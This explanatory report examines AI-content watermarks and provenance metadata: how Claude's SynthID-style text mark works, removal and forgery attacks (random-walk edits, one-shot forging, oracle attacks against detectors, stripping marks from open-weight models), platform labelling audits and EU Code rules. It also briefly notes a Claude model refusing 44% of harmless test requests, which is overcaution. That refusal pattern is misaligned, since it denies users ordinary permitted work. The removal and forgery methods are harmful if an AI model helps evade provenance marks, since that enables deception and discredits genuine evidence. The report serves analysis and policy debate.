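Some prompts have only one good answer, such as a request to solve a set of equations in a fixed format. The attack's random walk then has no other good answer to move to. Zhang and colleagues point out that this doesn't help the provider, because embedding a watermark also requires more than one good output to choose from.

A more serious objection is that small edits may not be able to turn one good output into another without producing bad ones along the way. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* through small edits. Partway through the edits, the story would probably stop making sense, so an attacker who accepts no loss of quality could never get from one to the other.

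The theorem also sets no limit on how long the walk takes. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this on text, using three watermarks and seven ways of making changes. They took two answers to the same prompt, altered one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which answer the result had come from. If the result no longer depended on the starting answer, the models would have been right about half the time. The models identified the right answer in all 4,555 tests, though some of the harder cases needed a stronger model.

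Judging the quality of the texts was also difficult. The best automatic judge scored 77% against human opinions on a measure that combines both kinds of error. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time on average, but this fell to about 10% after human reviewers ruled out texts that had become worse.

This is good evidence that the walk in the proof describes practical attacks poorly, but weaker evidence that watermarks are safe. Every altered text could still be traced to its origin, yet about a quarter had lost their marks, so an attack can succeed long before the walk removes all trace of the original text. The 10% average also includes methods that no sensible attacker would choose, some of which never worked. The most effective pairing of method and watermark succeeded 49% of the time after human review, although the reviewers checked at most 20 texts per pairing. The best automatic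 judge was a version of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and Zhang and colleagues expected judging to get easier as models improved.

People who build image watermarks mostly accept that a perfect one is impossible. *CLUE-MARK* (2024), which itself proposes a watermark, includes a short argument that no watermark can be both undetectable without the key and perfectly robust. If nobody without the key can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, swapping a marked picture for an unmarked one doesn't reduce quality. A perfectly robust detector must give the same answer after any change that preserves quality, so it would have to give the same answer for both pictures and couldn't detect the mark.

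Gowal and colleagues, who built SynthID, reply that a watermark can be useful without being strong. They argue that an attacker without access to SynthID's internals would need a lot of resources to attack it at scale, and they want it used alongside other tools, including signed metadata. Even Zhang and colleagues, who argue that strong watermarking is impossible, agree that weak watermarks have uses, such as keeping AI output out of training data and making cheating less convenient.

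The European Code of Practice's weaker commitment on deliberate attacks looks sensible, because probably no provider could meet a requirement to resist every attack.

### A false mark on a real photograph

An attacker can remove the watermark from an AI picture or forge one on a picture the system did not generate. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, describes two forms of forgery. A forger can transfer the mark from a generated picture to an existing one, or produce a new picture that carries the copied mark. The second method could make a company's system appear responsible for an abusive image it never generated.

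Forging a watermark no longer takes many marked images. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Elsahar, Lacatusu and colleagues (2025) forged several watermarks of the kind added after generation, using one marked image for each and no knowledge of how the watermark worked. *Reject and Report* points out that watermarks added during generation can also be forged from a single image.

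In copy protection, a forged mark was mostly a nuisance, but a forged "AI-made" mark can discredit evidence. Suppose a witness photographs soldiers shooting at a crowd, and an official circulates a copy with a forged mark. Anyone who checks that copy will get a positive result from a detector they have good reason to trust. The official benefits from what researchers call the "liar's dividend". When people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can more easily dismiss a genuine record as fake.

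The harm also falls on different people. When someone broke a film disc's encryption, the losses fell on a studio that had chosen to use it. The witness in this example never used an AI system, never agreed to any marking scheme and may not know that the altered copy exists. A forger also picks the photograph that matters most, whereas the detector's own false alarms, at one in a million, fall on more or less random pictures, most of them unimportant.

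SynthID's main defence is to tie each mark to its picture. Gowal and colleagues trained the encoder so that a mark taken from one picture is unlikely to work on another, which is meant to block the copy attack that researchers described in 2000. They also suggest storing a fingerprint, a compact numerical summary, of every picture the system generates, and accepting a mark only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint. A forger could copy the mark to the witness's photograph, but the detector would reject it because the provider would have no matching fingerprint.

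Fingerprints cost money to store, and the number of accidental matches grows with the collection, so a provider would eventually have to delete old ones. The European Code makes keeping them optional. The danger of forgery is a good reason to keep them, at least for pictures that people might use as evidence.

Fingerprints wouldn't settle every case, because a real photograph can also acquire a valid mark without forgery. According to Simons, the public detector checks whether AI created *or edited* a file. If a newspaper uses a marking AI tool to brighten the witness's photograph, the result may carry a genuine mark, and the provider's records will confirm it. Gowal and colleagues list partly AI-made pictures among the problems they still have to solve. Until they do, a detector that finds a mark should report only that an AI system may have handled the picture, which doesn't mean that the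 scene never happened.

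## Text watermarks: Claude's mark and the removal tools of August 2026

Text has much less room for a watermark than a picture does. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has more than 260,000 pixels that software can adjust slightly. An email might have only 300 words, and changing some of them would change what it says. The main text watermarks therefore act while the model is choosing its words, rather than altering finished text.

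### How a key chooses words

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, then ordinarily uses a random number to pick one according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where either "overcast" or "grey" would fit. In watermarked text, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead of a random number.

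Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed for its own chatbot, Gemini. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the method as a knockout tournament between candidate words. Here is a small one with three rounds and invented numbers. The model first draws eight candidates according to its probabilities, so a likely word can come up several times. Suppose it draws "grey" four times, "overcast" three times and "windy" once. The software then combines the key with the last four tokens, and from the result gives each word a 0 or a 1 for every round:

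| Word | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| overcast | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| windy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In each pair the word with the higher digit goes through, and chance decides ties:

1. "Overcast" beats "grey", and "windy" beats another "grey". The other two pairs are "grey" against "grey" and "overcast" against "overcast", so one of each goes through.
2. "Grey" beats "overcast". "Windy" and the other "overcast" tie, and chance picks "overcast".
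3. "Overcast" beats "grey", and the model writes "overcast".

The winning word has two 1s among its three digits, while a word chosen without the key would average one and a half. If the preceding words were different, the digits would change, and "grey" might win.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Drawing the candidates one by one would then require more than a billion per word, so a practical version calculates the odds directly. That version slowed one test model by 0.57%.

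To check a text, the detector works out the digits for each token again and averages them:

score = number of 1s ÷ (number of rounds × number of tokens)

Human text scores about 0.5, because without the key the digits are like coin tosses, and marked text tends to score higher. The detector needs the key and the text but not the model. SynthID-Text can skip the tournament when the same few tokens have already appeared in a response, since repeating the same bias could make the text loop.

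### Counting the matches

A simpler count, with one digit per word, shows how strong the evidence is. Call a word a match if its digit is 1. In 200 words of human text about 100 will match, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If a marked text has 130 matches, it is

z = (130 − 100) ÷ √50 ≈ 4.2

standard deviations above the human average. Human text gets that far by luck less than once in 50,000 times.

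If somebody rewrites the text and halves the excess, 115 matches remain and the z-score falls to about 2.1. Human text reaches that score about once in 50 times, which is far too often for a school to rely on. If the text were four times as long, the same rewriting would leave 460 matches where chance gives 400. The standard deviation would only double, to about 14.1, so the z-score would still be about 4.2. Halving the excess therefore makes the watermark undetectable in a product review but can leave it detectable in a long report.

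Real detectors can use more elaborate scores. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a rival watermark, tests SynthID-Text with a z-score instead of the trained classifier that came with it. One reason is that the classifier's results depend on its training texts, and a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation.

### Facts and code

The key can favour a word only when the model has more than one to choose from. In a single match, if the two candidates are different words, the winner has a 1 unless both have a 0, which gives a probability of three quarters. If both candidates are the same word, the key has nothing to choose between, and the digit is 1 half the time. The chance of a match is therefore

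½ + *d* ÷ 4

where *d* is the probability that two draws give different words. With invented values of *d*, the effect on 200 words looks like this:

| Kind of text | *d* | Expected matches | z-score | Words needed for a z-score of 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended prose | 60% | 130 | 4.2 | 200 |
| Factual summary | 20% | 110 | 1.4 | 1,800 |
| Code with few free choices | 4% | 102 | 0.3 | 45,000 |

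More rounds strengthen the signal, but each one uses up some of the available choice of words and adds less than the round before. The watermark has nothing to act on when a fact leaves only one correct word. Anthropic's example is the title of Isaac Newton's most famous work, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". Code often has to be just as exact, though its comments leave more freedom.

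Dathathri and colleagues also note that larger or more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next words. Text watermarks may therefore get weaker as models improve, unless designers compensate.

### The announcement and the roll-out

Anthropic disclosed the watermark on its support pages in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported on 12 August that models launched in the EU after 2 August would mark their text "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide". Two days later Anthropic explained at greater length that it had signed the European Code of Practice in July, along with about 190 others, and was applying the mark everywhere because it had no durable way to limit it by region. The European rule therefore also changed what Claude writes for people in countries without such a rule.

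Older models followed over the autumn, ahead of the legal deadline of 2 December. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) records that Anthropic still listed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as unmarked on 23 September, but as marked by 8 November. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks. It warned that text from six of the older models may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes certain default settings.

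Anthropic acknowledges that its key cannot show that a human wrote an unmarked text, identify text from another company's AI, or distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, but replacing every word will. Anthropic adds that it is arguable whether a text rewritten that thoroughly is still AI-generated, which is a fair point if a person did the rewriting.

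### The removal tools

Tools advertised as removing the mark appeared within days. The Next Web reports that Guillaume Meyer built the first version of the most popular one in about five hours. The tool had more than 4,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by 13 August and more than 14,000 by 19 August. American searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60% in a week. Another developer reported going from zero to 8,500 users in a day, but Business Insider could not verify the figure.

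These figures show interest in the tools, but they don't show how many people removed a watermark. A GitHub star is roughly a bookmark and takes one click. Many people may have starred the tools in protest.

It is also unclear whether the tools worked, because when they appeared nobody outside Anthropic had a detector to test them with. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) summarised an investigation by the news site Bleeping Computer, which found that many of the tools only stripped metadata or hidden characters. Claude's watermark uses neither, so removing them does not affect it. Some developers, including Meyer, admitted at the time that the part of their tools meant to deal with word choices did not work yet. The Next Web later described Meyer's tool as also rewriting text, but with no guarantee that this removes the mark.

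The first removal tools may have come out before there was any marked text to test them on. The Next Web dates the start of marking to 2 August, but Anthropic's post of 14 August described the watermark as a feature of future models.

People who used DeCSS on a DVD could tell it had worked because the film played. Someone who runs an essay through a watermark remover gets back much the same essay and has to trust the developer that the watermark is gone. This is an obstacle for casual removers, who can't tell a good tool from a useless one. SC Media points out that it is also a security risk, because people who badly want a tool they can't check may install something harmful.

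Edwards expects the watermark to hold up in general consumer and commercial use, because most people don't bother with dubious outside apps. The tools apparently break no European law, so the deterrents are the effort of using them and doubts about whether to trust them.

### What lawful users objected to

Some subscribers cancelled, and many of the objections came from people with nothing to hide. Axios noted that a press release drafted by people could end up with an AI mark even if a communications team used Claude only to tidy, translate or format it. Small businesses and fiction writers had the same worry about their own work. Meyer told Business Insider that he favours attribution but objects to a method that "treats authorship as a binary thing". Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* adds that quoting a passage from Claude can carry the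 mark into somebody else's document.

Anthropic replied that proofread text usually carries little or no detectable mark, because nearly all of the words are still the writer's. That answers the worry about proofreading fairly well, but not the one about translation. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the whole text carries the mark even if a person wrote the original. The European Commission's guidelines treat translation as a minor alteration that needs no mark, so on this point Anthropic marks more than the law requires.

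Watermark detection is likely to affect people who write in a second language most. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that OpenAI built a text watermark and explained in 2024 why it had not released it. One reason was that detection would disproportionately affect non-native speakers, who rely more on AI to help them write.

A watermark need not make a single response worse, although critics also objected that any interference with a model's choice of words must do so. Averaged over all possible keys, each of the two candidates in a match is equally likely to win, so the winner has the same odds as one ordinary draw. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The drawback appears across many responses, where using one fixed key makes answers to the same prompt more alike. SynthID-Text also has a stronger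 setting, with more than two candidates in each match, that reduces quality somewhat. Anthropic has not published its settings, though its description fits the two-candidate version.

In Google's test of quality, the largest one, Dathathri and colleagues compared about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses. The rates at which users clicked thumbs-up and thumbs-down differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a separate test on 3,000 questions, human raters had no significant preference either. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are a crude measure of quality, though, and an average over every kind of conversation could hide a problem in one kind.

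Users worried most about code. Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. On prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random seed, the starting number for a model's random choices. On code, it lowered one model's correctness by about three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other, while the detector did little better than guessing. A similar drop in Claude's correctness would matter to a programmer. The EU's marking duty doesn't cover source code, so a provider would lose almost nothing by switching the watermark off for code, if it could.

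*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, told Euractiv that watermarking lowers quality only in very short texts. That would be a second reason for the Code's 200-token threshold, besides the fact that short texts give only weak evidence of a watermark.

Users also feared that the mark would identify them. Anthropic says the mark carries no information about a person, an organisation or a chat, and the published method doesn't encode any. But a provider could give each customer a different key and then see which key matches a text. Nemecek and colleagues note that no outside test can distinguish separate keys from a single shared one, so only an audit of how Anthropic manages its keys could show which it uses. Outsiders can check whether the text contains hidden characters or uses extra tokens, and on those points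 the evidence so far supports Anthropic's account.

### Who may use the detector

In August Anthropic promised a detector soon. In early December the detector was still in private preview, open to organisations such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, schools and universities, and to selected companies that have to check their own Claude output. Stellman (2026) noted on 20 November, in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, that most people still had no way to test a text. Anthropic also has a free public checker, but it reads only the signed metadata in files, according to the company's *Check if a file was made with Claude*.

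The Code permits this restriction as long as experts with a legitimate need still get access. But Bontcheva and colleagues made it temporary under Sub-measure 2.1.2, so it has to end once more reliable detectors have become the state of the art.

The Code allows providers to restrict access to text detectors on grounds of reliability, but providers also have a security reason to do so. Konrad Kollnig told Business Insider that once a detector is public, anyone can check a text and build tools to remove the mark. Developers could use the detector to test whether their removal tools work, or to carry out an oracle attack, in which they repeatedly edit a text and check it until the detector no longer finds the mark. A more reliable detector would remove the Code's reason for restricting access, but it would also give attackers more useful results.

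Even with restricted access, providers have to trust a large group of users. The Code requires signatories to give media, researchers, educational institutions and several other groups free access "without any restriction on the volume of requests", though elsewhere it encourages rate limits as a defence against attacks. Thousands of universities and newsrooms could qualify for this unlimited access, and one stolen or carelessly managed account might give an attacker as many answers as they need. Providers can still watch for suspicious patterns of use.

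Secrecy can also be unfair to writers. A novelist accused of using Claude can't run the detector on the disputed chapter, while the accuser may work for a newspaper that can. Nemecek and colleagues want providers to release matched texts with and without the mark, and a detector that returns a confidence score instead of a plain yes or no. A score would make independent tests much better, but it would also give an attacker more information with each query, so it should probably be available only to vetted auditors. *Watermarking* (2026) proposes an audit for Article 50 with two separate limits on error, one for wrongly attributing a text to a provider and one for wrongly ruling the provider out. Separate limits make sense because the first kind of error hurts an innocent writer and the second lets a marked text go undetected.

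Claude's key also cannot identify text from ChatGPT or Gemini, so a thorough reader would have to query each company in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a shared detector or a readable signal showing which one to use.

### Looking for the mark from outside

In September, Desyatirikov tried to find out whether Claude was watermarked, without having the key or the detector. Desyatirikov started from a published test that asks a model to repeat a string of digits and then choose one of four words, such as types of fruit. SynthID-Text makes some words more likely depending on the preceding tokens, so changing the digits should shift a watermarked model's choices consistently. Desyatirikov tried the test on Claude Fable 5.1 in ten configurations and found no mark, although Anthropic says that model has one.

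An experiment on an open model suggested a possible reason. A small change to SynthID-Text made it treat the words in the user's prompt as already used. It then left the mark out of the part of the text that the test checked, while the rest stayed marked. Whether Claude works this way is unknown.

Desyatirikov then redesigned the test so that the model had to write a long number in a form not given in the prompt. This time Fable's choices shifted with the digits, while the choices of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, both still unmarked, hardly changed. The result was still inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some numbers much more often than others. An unmarked open model also showed a shift about as large as Fable's.

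The evidence improved when Anthropic extended the mark to the two older models. One of them then showed a shift of the same size and pattern as Fable's, with no refusals. A watermark is therefore the most likely explanation, but reaching that conclusion took thousands of queries, and the test can't show whether a particular essay or email is marked. Testing whether the removal tools work would require Anthropic's own detector, and nobody seems to have published such a test.

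## Signed metadata, platforms and models that carry no mark

Most people who post an AI picture never try to remove its mark, but many of their readers see no label anyway. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for a photograph of a flooded railway station, saves the result and posts it on a social network. Readers will see a label based on the mark only if all of this happens:

1. The generator adds a mark.
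2. The mark survives while the user saves or edits the picture.
3. The network reads the mark before its own software discards it.
4. That software understands the kind of mark the generator used.
5. The network puts the label where readers will notice it.

If each of the five steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the label would reach readers 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A watermark usually survives the second and third steps better than metadata does, but it doesn't help with the other three.

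### What a signature proves

C2PA calls its signed record a *manifest*. Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse's *Content ARCs* describes it as a set of *assertions*, or statements about how the file was made or edited. The only compulsory assertion is a hash, a short number that is calculated from the content and changes if anyone alters the content. The signer then signs the whole set. If a picture includes parts of older pictures, its manifest can include theirs, so a reader can trace its history.

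Software that checks a manifest also checks the signer's certificate, in which a recognised authority states whose key it is. If everything matches, the holder of that key signed this record for this exact content, though the record could still be false.

False signatures matter little for AI marks, because an AI company has hardly any reason to sign a real photograph as AI-made. They matter far more for cameras, whose makers use the same standard to sign photographs as genuine. In August 2025 Nikon gave its Z6III camera the ability to sign pictures. Within weeks a photographer got around it with the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which blends a stored picture with a new one. The mode accepted a stored picture from another source, and the camera signed the result as its own photograph with its own key, so nobody had to steal one.

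Nikon suspended the service in September and revoked the certificates it had issued. When the makers of Blu-ray's encryption revoked a key, this did not affect discs already sold. Nikon's revocation did affect existing photographs, both genuine and false, so photographers who had done nothing wrong also lost their proof of authenticity.

Under the European Code of Practice, the signed record must indicate whether AI generated or manipulated the content, but the name of the system and the type of edit are optional. Tech Policy Press' *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now in Effect* calls this the Code's main gap. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, had asked in its *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* for information about tools and edits to be compulsory, and for anything that could identify a person to be left out by default. That rule seems better,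 because a newspaper that uses AI to brighten a photograph needs a record that distinguishes brightening from inventing the scene.

A provider can also guard against lost records by keeping a copy of each one in a database and finding it again through a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture. The international standard for picture fingerprints uses 64 bits. Balan and colleagues calculate the chance that at least two of *n* pictures share a fingerprint as roughly

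1 − e^(−*n*²/2⁶⁵)

which reaches about 50% at 5 billion pictures. One accidental match among 5 billion would do little harm, but the formula assumes that fingerprints are spread evenly. In practice, the standard's decades-old method often fails to separate similar pictures, so false matches are much more common. Each one could attach an AI record to a real photograph.

### What happened to ordinary uploads

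In October 2025 journalists made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials, and posted it to eight social platforms using the default settings. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), every platform removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers anything, and it put the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that they had to click to open. The version of Sora for software developers added neither Content Credentials nor a visible logo to its videos.

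Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test that autumn, posting AI images and videos on five platforms over three weeks. Indicator's *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* reports that only 169 of the 516 posts, or 33%, received a correct label. Pinterest did best, labelling 55% of the images. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its own in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

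Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* found that every platform had improved except Instagram, which labelled 15 of 105 images. Many of the remaining failures came from mismatched formats, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), a commentary by IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry. Meta's generator writes a simple tag, while OpenAI's and Google's write C2PA records using different versions of the standard.

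| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What it appeared to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | OpenAI's and Google's records, but not Meta's tag |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's records and Meta's tag, but not Google's records |
| YouTube | about 50% | All of OpenAI's content, but not some of Meta's |
| TikTok | about a third | Not some of Meta's content |
| Instagram | 14% | Meta's tag, but not C2PA records |

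LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised files from two of the three companies. If each company supplied about a third of the test files, that alone explains the 67%. IPTC recommends that every generator write both formats, which would take little work and no new research.

Both audits took place before the European and Californian duties began. They also covered favourable cases, since the generators came from large companies that had promised to mark their output, and the platforms had all promised to label it. The rate for AI pictures in general was probably lower, because only a minority of widely used image generators had adequate marking before the law required it.

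The labelling rate also determines how much a reader can learn from a missing label. Suppose half the pictures in a feed are AI-made and the platform never labels a real one. If it labels 67% of the AI pictures, an unlabelled picture has about a 25% chance of being AI-made. At Instagram's 14%, the chance is 46%, close to the original 50%. A reader who has seen a few labels and assumes that the platform labels most AI pictures would be badly misled about the unlabelled ones.

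Some platforms don't show users all the information they have. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped build C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) reports that YouTube and TikTok have ways to detect AI video but don't always alert viewers right away.

A reader who suspects an unlabelled output can try the generator's own detector, if there is one. In August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS checked 13 companies whose tools were popular enough to fall under California's law. They found no dedicated public detector for seven of them, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Only one of the detectors they did find recognised every test image from its own company's generator. Existing systems had until December to comply with the European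 duty, but California's was already in force.

Detectors can also miss marks after ordinary changes. The EBU, the alliance of European public broadcasters, reviewed the detectors available in summer 2026 and saw Google's fail on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI picture (EBU, 2026). Reuters found in a July test that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. The Code lists cropping and filming a screen among the typical operations that marks should survive.

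### Signatories and shared detectors

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). Only 103 of them had signed the section on marking and detection. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but many of the other 97 are small, little-known firms.

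Several large developers were missing from that section:

- Adobe, Amazon, Apple and Elon Musk's xAI
- Midjourney and Stability AI, which make image generators
- ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices
- the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

These companies may still mark their output. Adobe helped to found C2PA, and ByteDance's TikTok released a detector in the summer. The AI Act binds them whether or not they sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on AI-generated content*. But according to the Code, a company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are adequate, and different national authorities will judge them separately. Such a company also isn't bound by the Code's specific commitments, including the one to make detectors work together.

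That promise matters because someone with an unfamiliar picture doesn't know which company's detector to try. Measure 3.4 of the Code approaches the problem in stages. Signatories must follow established standards for metadata from the start, which in practice means C2PA, since IPTC considers it the only technology that fits the Code's description. No comparable standard existed for watermarks, so signatories have until 2 February 2027 to adopt at least one of these:

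- a standard access method, through which one checking service can send a picture to the relevant companies' detectors
- a *signpost*, a mark in the content that anyone can read and that indicates which detector to use
- a shared detector, run by a group of signatories and open to any other signatory
- another solution that works comparably well.

The second draft required a publicly readable watermark for images, audio and video. The final version made it one option among several, according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Freshfields.

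The signpost the drafters gave up would have reduced false alarms as well as traffic. Suppose a service without one sends a real photograph to 103 separate detectors, one for each signatory, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one reports a mark is 1 − 0.999¹⁰³, or almost 10%. With a false positive rate of one in a million, the chance is about one in 10,000. Many signatories will share detectors, so the real number of queries should be smaller, but a detector accurate enough to use alone may still produce too many false alarms when used with many others.

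Anyone can read a signpost, so an attacker can easily check whether an attempt to remove it has worked. If it has, the service would have to query every detector again. The Code requires signatories to choose something that does not weaken their other watermarks.

SDMI's members had to agree on a common technology and never did. The Code avoids that deadlock by letting each signatory choose its own, but this could produce several incompatible systems, each used by a different group of companies. OpenAI has already adopted Google's SynthID watermark, while Meta uses its own, Content Seal. Under Measure 3.4, shared detectors should work with other systems, but only "to the extent technically feasible".

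Bontcheva and colleagues also planned for companies that shut down. A signatory that closes its detector without replacing it must hand the detector over to the authorities, so that they can still check older content. Without this rule, a bankruptcy could leave no way to check millions of marked pictures.

### Who benefits from a working label

AI companies have mixed incentives to mark their output well. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) argue that a company can improve its reputation just by announcing a watermark, without letting anybody verify that it works. A company that acts alone also risks losing users to competitors who leave their output unmarked. An open detector helps attackers, while a closed one is expensive to run securely.

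A duty that applies to every provider removes much of the disadvantage of marking first. It does less to improve quality, because customers can't tell a weak watermark from a strong one. Independent tests would help. WITNESS asked that signatories publish summaries of their test results, but the final Code only requires them to give documentation to the authorities on request.

Platforms have the weakest incentive to label AI content. Labeling takes engineering work and may make a popular post less appealing, and the AI Act doesn't require platforms to read or preserve marks. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at Berkeley, told Indicator that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Google and Meta can't convincingly blame technical difficulty, because they own both the generators and the platforms that missed their output. China already requires platforms to check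 for marks, and California's platform duties begin in January 2027, so the next audits may show whether legal duties work better than voluntary promises.

Camera makers are in the best position, because people who buy a camera that signs photographs want the record to last. Proof of where a picture came from helps a news photographer sell it. Copy protection lacked this advantage because its customers mostly gained by removing it. But camera makers still depend on platforms that discard the record on upload, and Nikon's experience suggests that a maker can lose its customers' trust through a single mistake in the camera's software.

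### Models on the user's own computer

Users run an open-weight model on their own computers and decide which programs to run with it. Most watermarks come from separate code that is not in the downloaded weights. When Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight image generator, came out in 2022, its sample program marked each picture in one short step, and a user who deleted that step got the same picture without the mark.

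Handing out the marking code creates a second problem, because whoever has it can also mark real photographs. Signed metadata is no easier to protect. A program that signs pictures on a home computer needs the private key on that computer, where the computer's owner can look for it, much as programmers found the keys in DVD software. The Code requires signatories to keep signing keys confidential except where the circumstances don't allow it, and gives local use as the example.

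The alternative is to train the mark into the weights, so that there is no separate step to delete. Many image generators first produce a compressed version of a picture and then use a network called a decoder to turn it into pixels. Stable Signature, a method from researchers at Meta and elsewhere, retrains the decoder so that every picture it produces contains the same hidden message. Text models can similarly learn a watermark by training on watermarked text until they reproduce its bias in word choice.

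Removing such a mark takes more skill than deleting a line of code, but users have the whole model, so they can swap the decoder for an unmarked one from a compatible model or train it further on ordinary pictures until the message fades. WITNESS, which favours these marks, concedes that current techniques don't fully resist heavy retraining or the merging of several models. The developer also can't change the mark in copies that people have already downloaded. If someone works out how to forge it, the forgeries will pass as genuine for as long as detectors accept the mark.

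The first draft of the Code would have required signatories that release open-weight models to use "structural marking techniques encoded in the weights during model training". This was meant to help other companies that build products on those models comply with the law. Open-source developers objected, mainly because they questioned whether it was technically feasible, and the drafters dropped the requirement. The final text only encourages model makers to add watermarks to the models themselves.

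WITNESS had urged the drafters to keep the measure because no later duty covers private users. A company that offers an open-weight model to the public through a website is a provider and must mark the output. Someone who runs the same model at home for personal, non-professional use is neither a provider nor a deployer under the Act. WITNESS argued that people who spread disinformation would therefore face no obstacle. It proposed that the original developer train a mark into the model, that those who adapt the model preserve the mark where possible, and that sites hosting models for download check that it is still there. It acknowledged that these steps would be imperfect but argued that they would still make misuse harder.

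The argument is sound for people who download a popular model and use it unmodified, because their pictures would be marked by default and most of them would have no reason to change that. It is weaker for a skilled propagandist, who needs only one unmarked model. Many such models are already on people's hard drives, and no new rule can recall them, just as the American law on digital audio recorders never covered the computers that people used to copy music. The measure would also have bound only signatories. Meta, Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs have signed the Code's marking section, but Stability AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not. A stricter Code might have led more developers to stay out.

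Hosting sites may be the most practical place to enforce marking, because there are few of them and most people who want a model go there first. From January 2027, California will prohibit sites that offer generative AI systems for download from knowingly offering one that fails to add the required disclosures. A large site can enforce that rule for well-known models, but it can't stop people from sharing files elsewhere.

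Defenders of the final Code can reply that most people use hosted services, where the provider controls the marking. This is very likely true, since running a good model at home takes a powerful computer and some patience, while a chatbot works on any phone. But it is hard to find reliable figures for the share of AI content that comes from open-weight models on private computers, partly because nobody can count it.

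The reply is also about volume, and harm may be distributed very differently. If models run at home produced only 1% of AI pictures, marking the other 99% would still help platforms label their feeds and developers keep AI output out of their training data. But that 1% could include a large share of the deliberate fakes, because the people who make them can choose which model to use.

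## What marking does with ordinary users and with people who want to evade it

Even when a rule gets most AI output marked, most deceptive output can still go unmarked, because people who deceive on purpose have the strongest reason to avoid a mark. Whether they avoid it depends on what they gain and on the effort and risk involved.

| | Reason to evade | Cost of evasion | What a mark can deliver |
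|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Usually none | Never considers it | A readable record of origin for most AI output, if platforms look for it |
| Casual remover | A grade, a reputation, an audience | Minutes with a free tool, plus doubt about whether it worked | Some deterrence while the tools are unreliable |
| Determined evader | Money, political influence, abuse | Setting up an unmarked generator once | Little, except against those who get careless |

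### Ordinary users

For ordinary users, the weak point in marking is the platform. In Google's own tests, its image watermark survived nearly all everyday editing. But when Indicator's auditors posted AI pictures and videos in 2025 without removing any marks, platforms labelled only a third of them.

Some honest users would still prefer their posts to go unlabelled. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes two experiments at Copenhagen Business School in which almost 700 participants saw identical posts labelled as human-made, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. On posts meant to stir emotion, such as a travel influencer's sunset, the "AI-generated" label lowered emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points. On informative posts, the drop was about 27 points. The "AI-enhanced" label had roughly half the effect.

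Those numbers come from an experiment in which people noticed the label, which they may not do on real platforms. Michael Wessel, one of the researchers, cites Meta figures showing that about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels. More people see the labels than that, since they can read one without clicking on it, but Wessel thinks many platforms deliberately make labels easy to overlook. A prominent label informs readers better, but it also gives honest influencers and small businesses a commercial reason to look for a removal tool.

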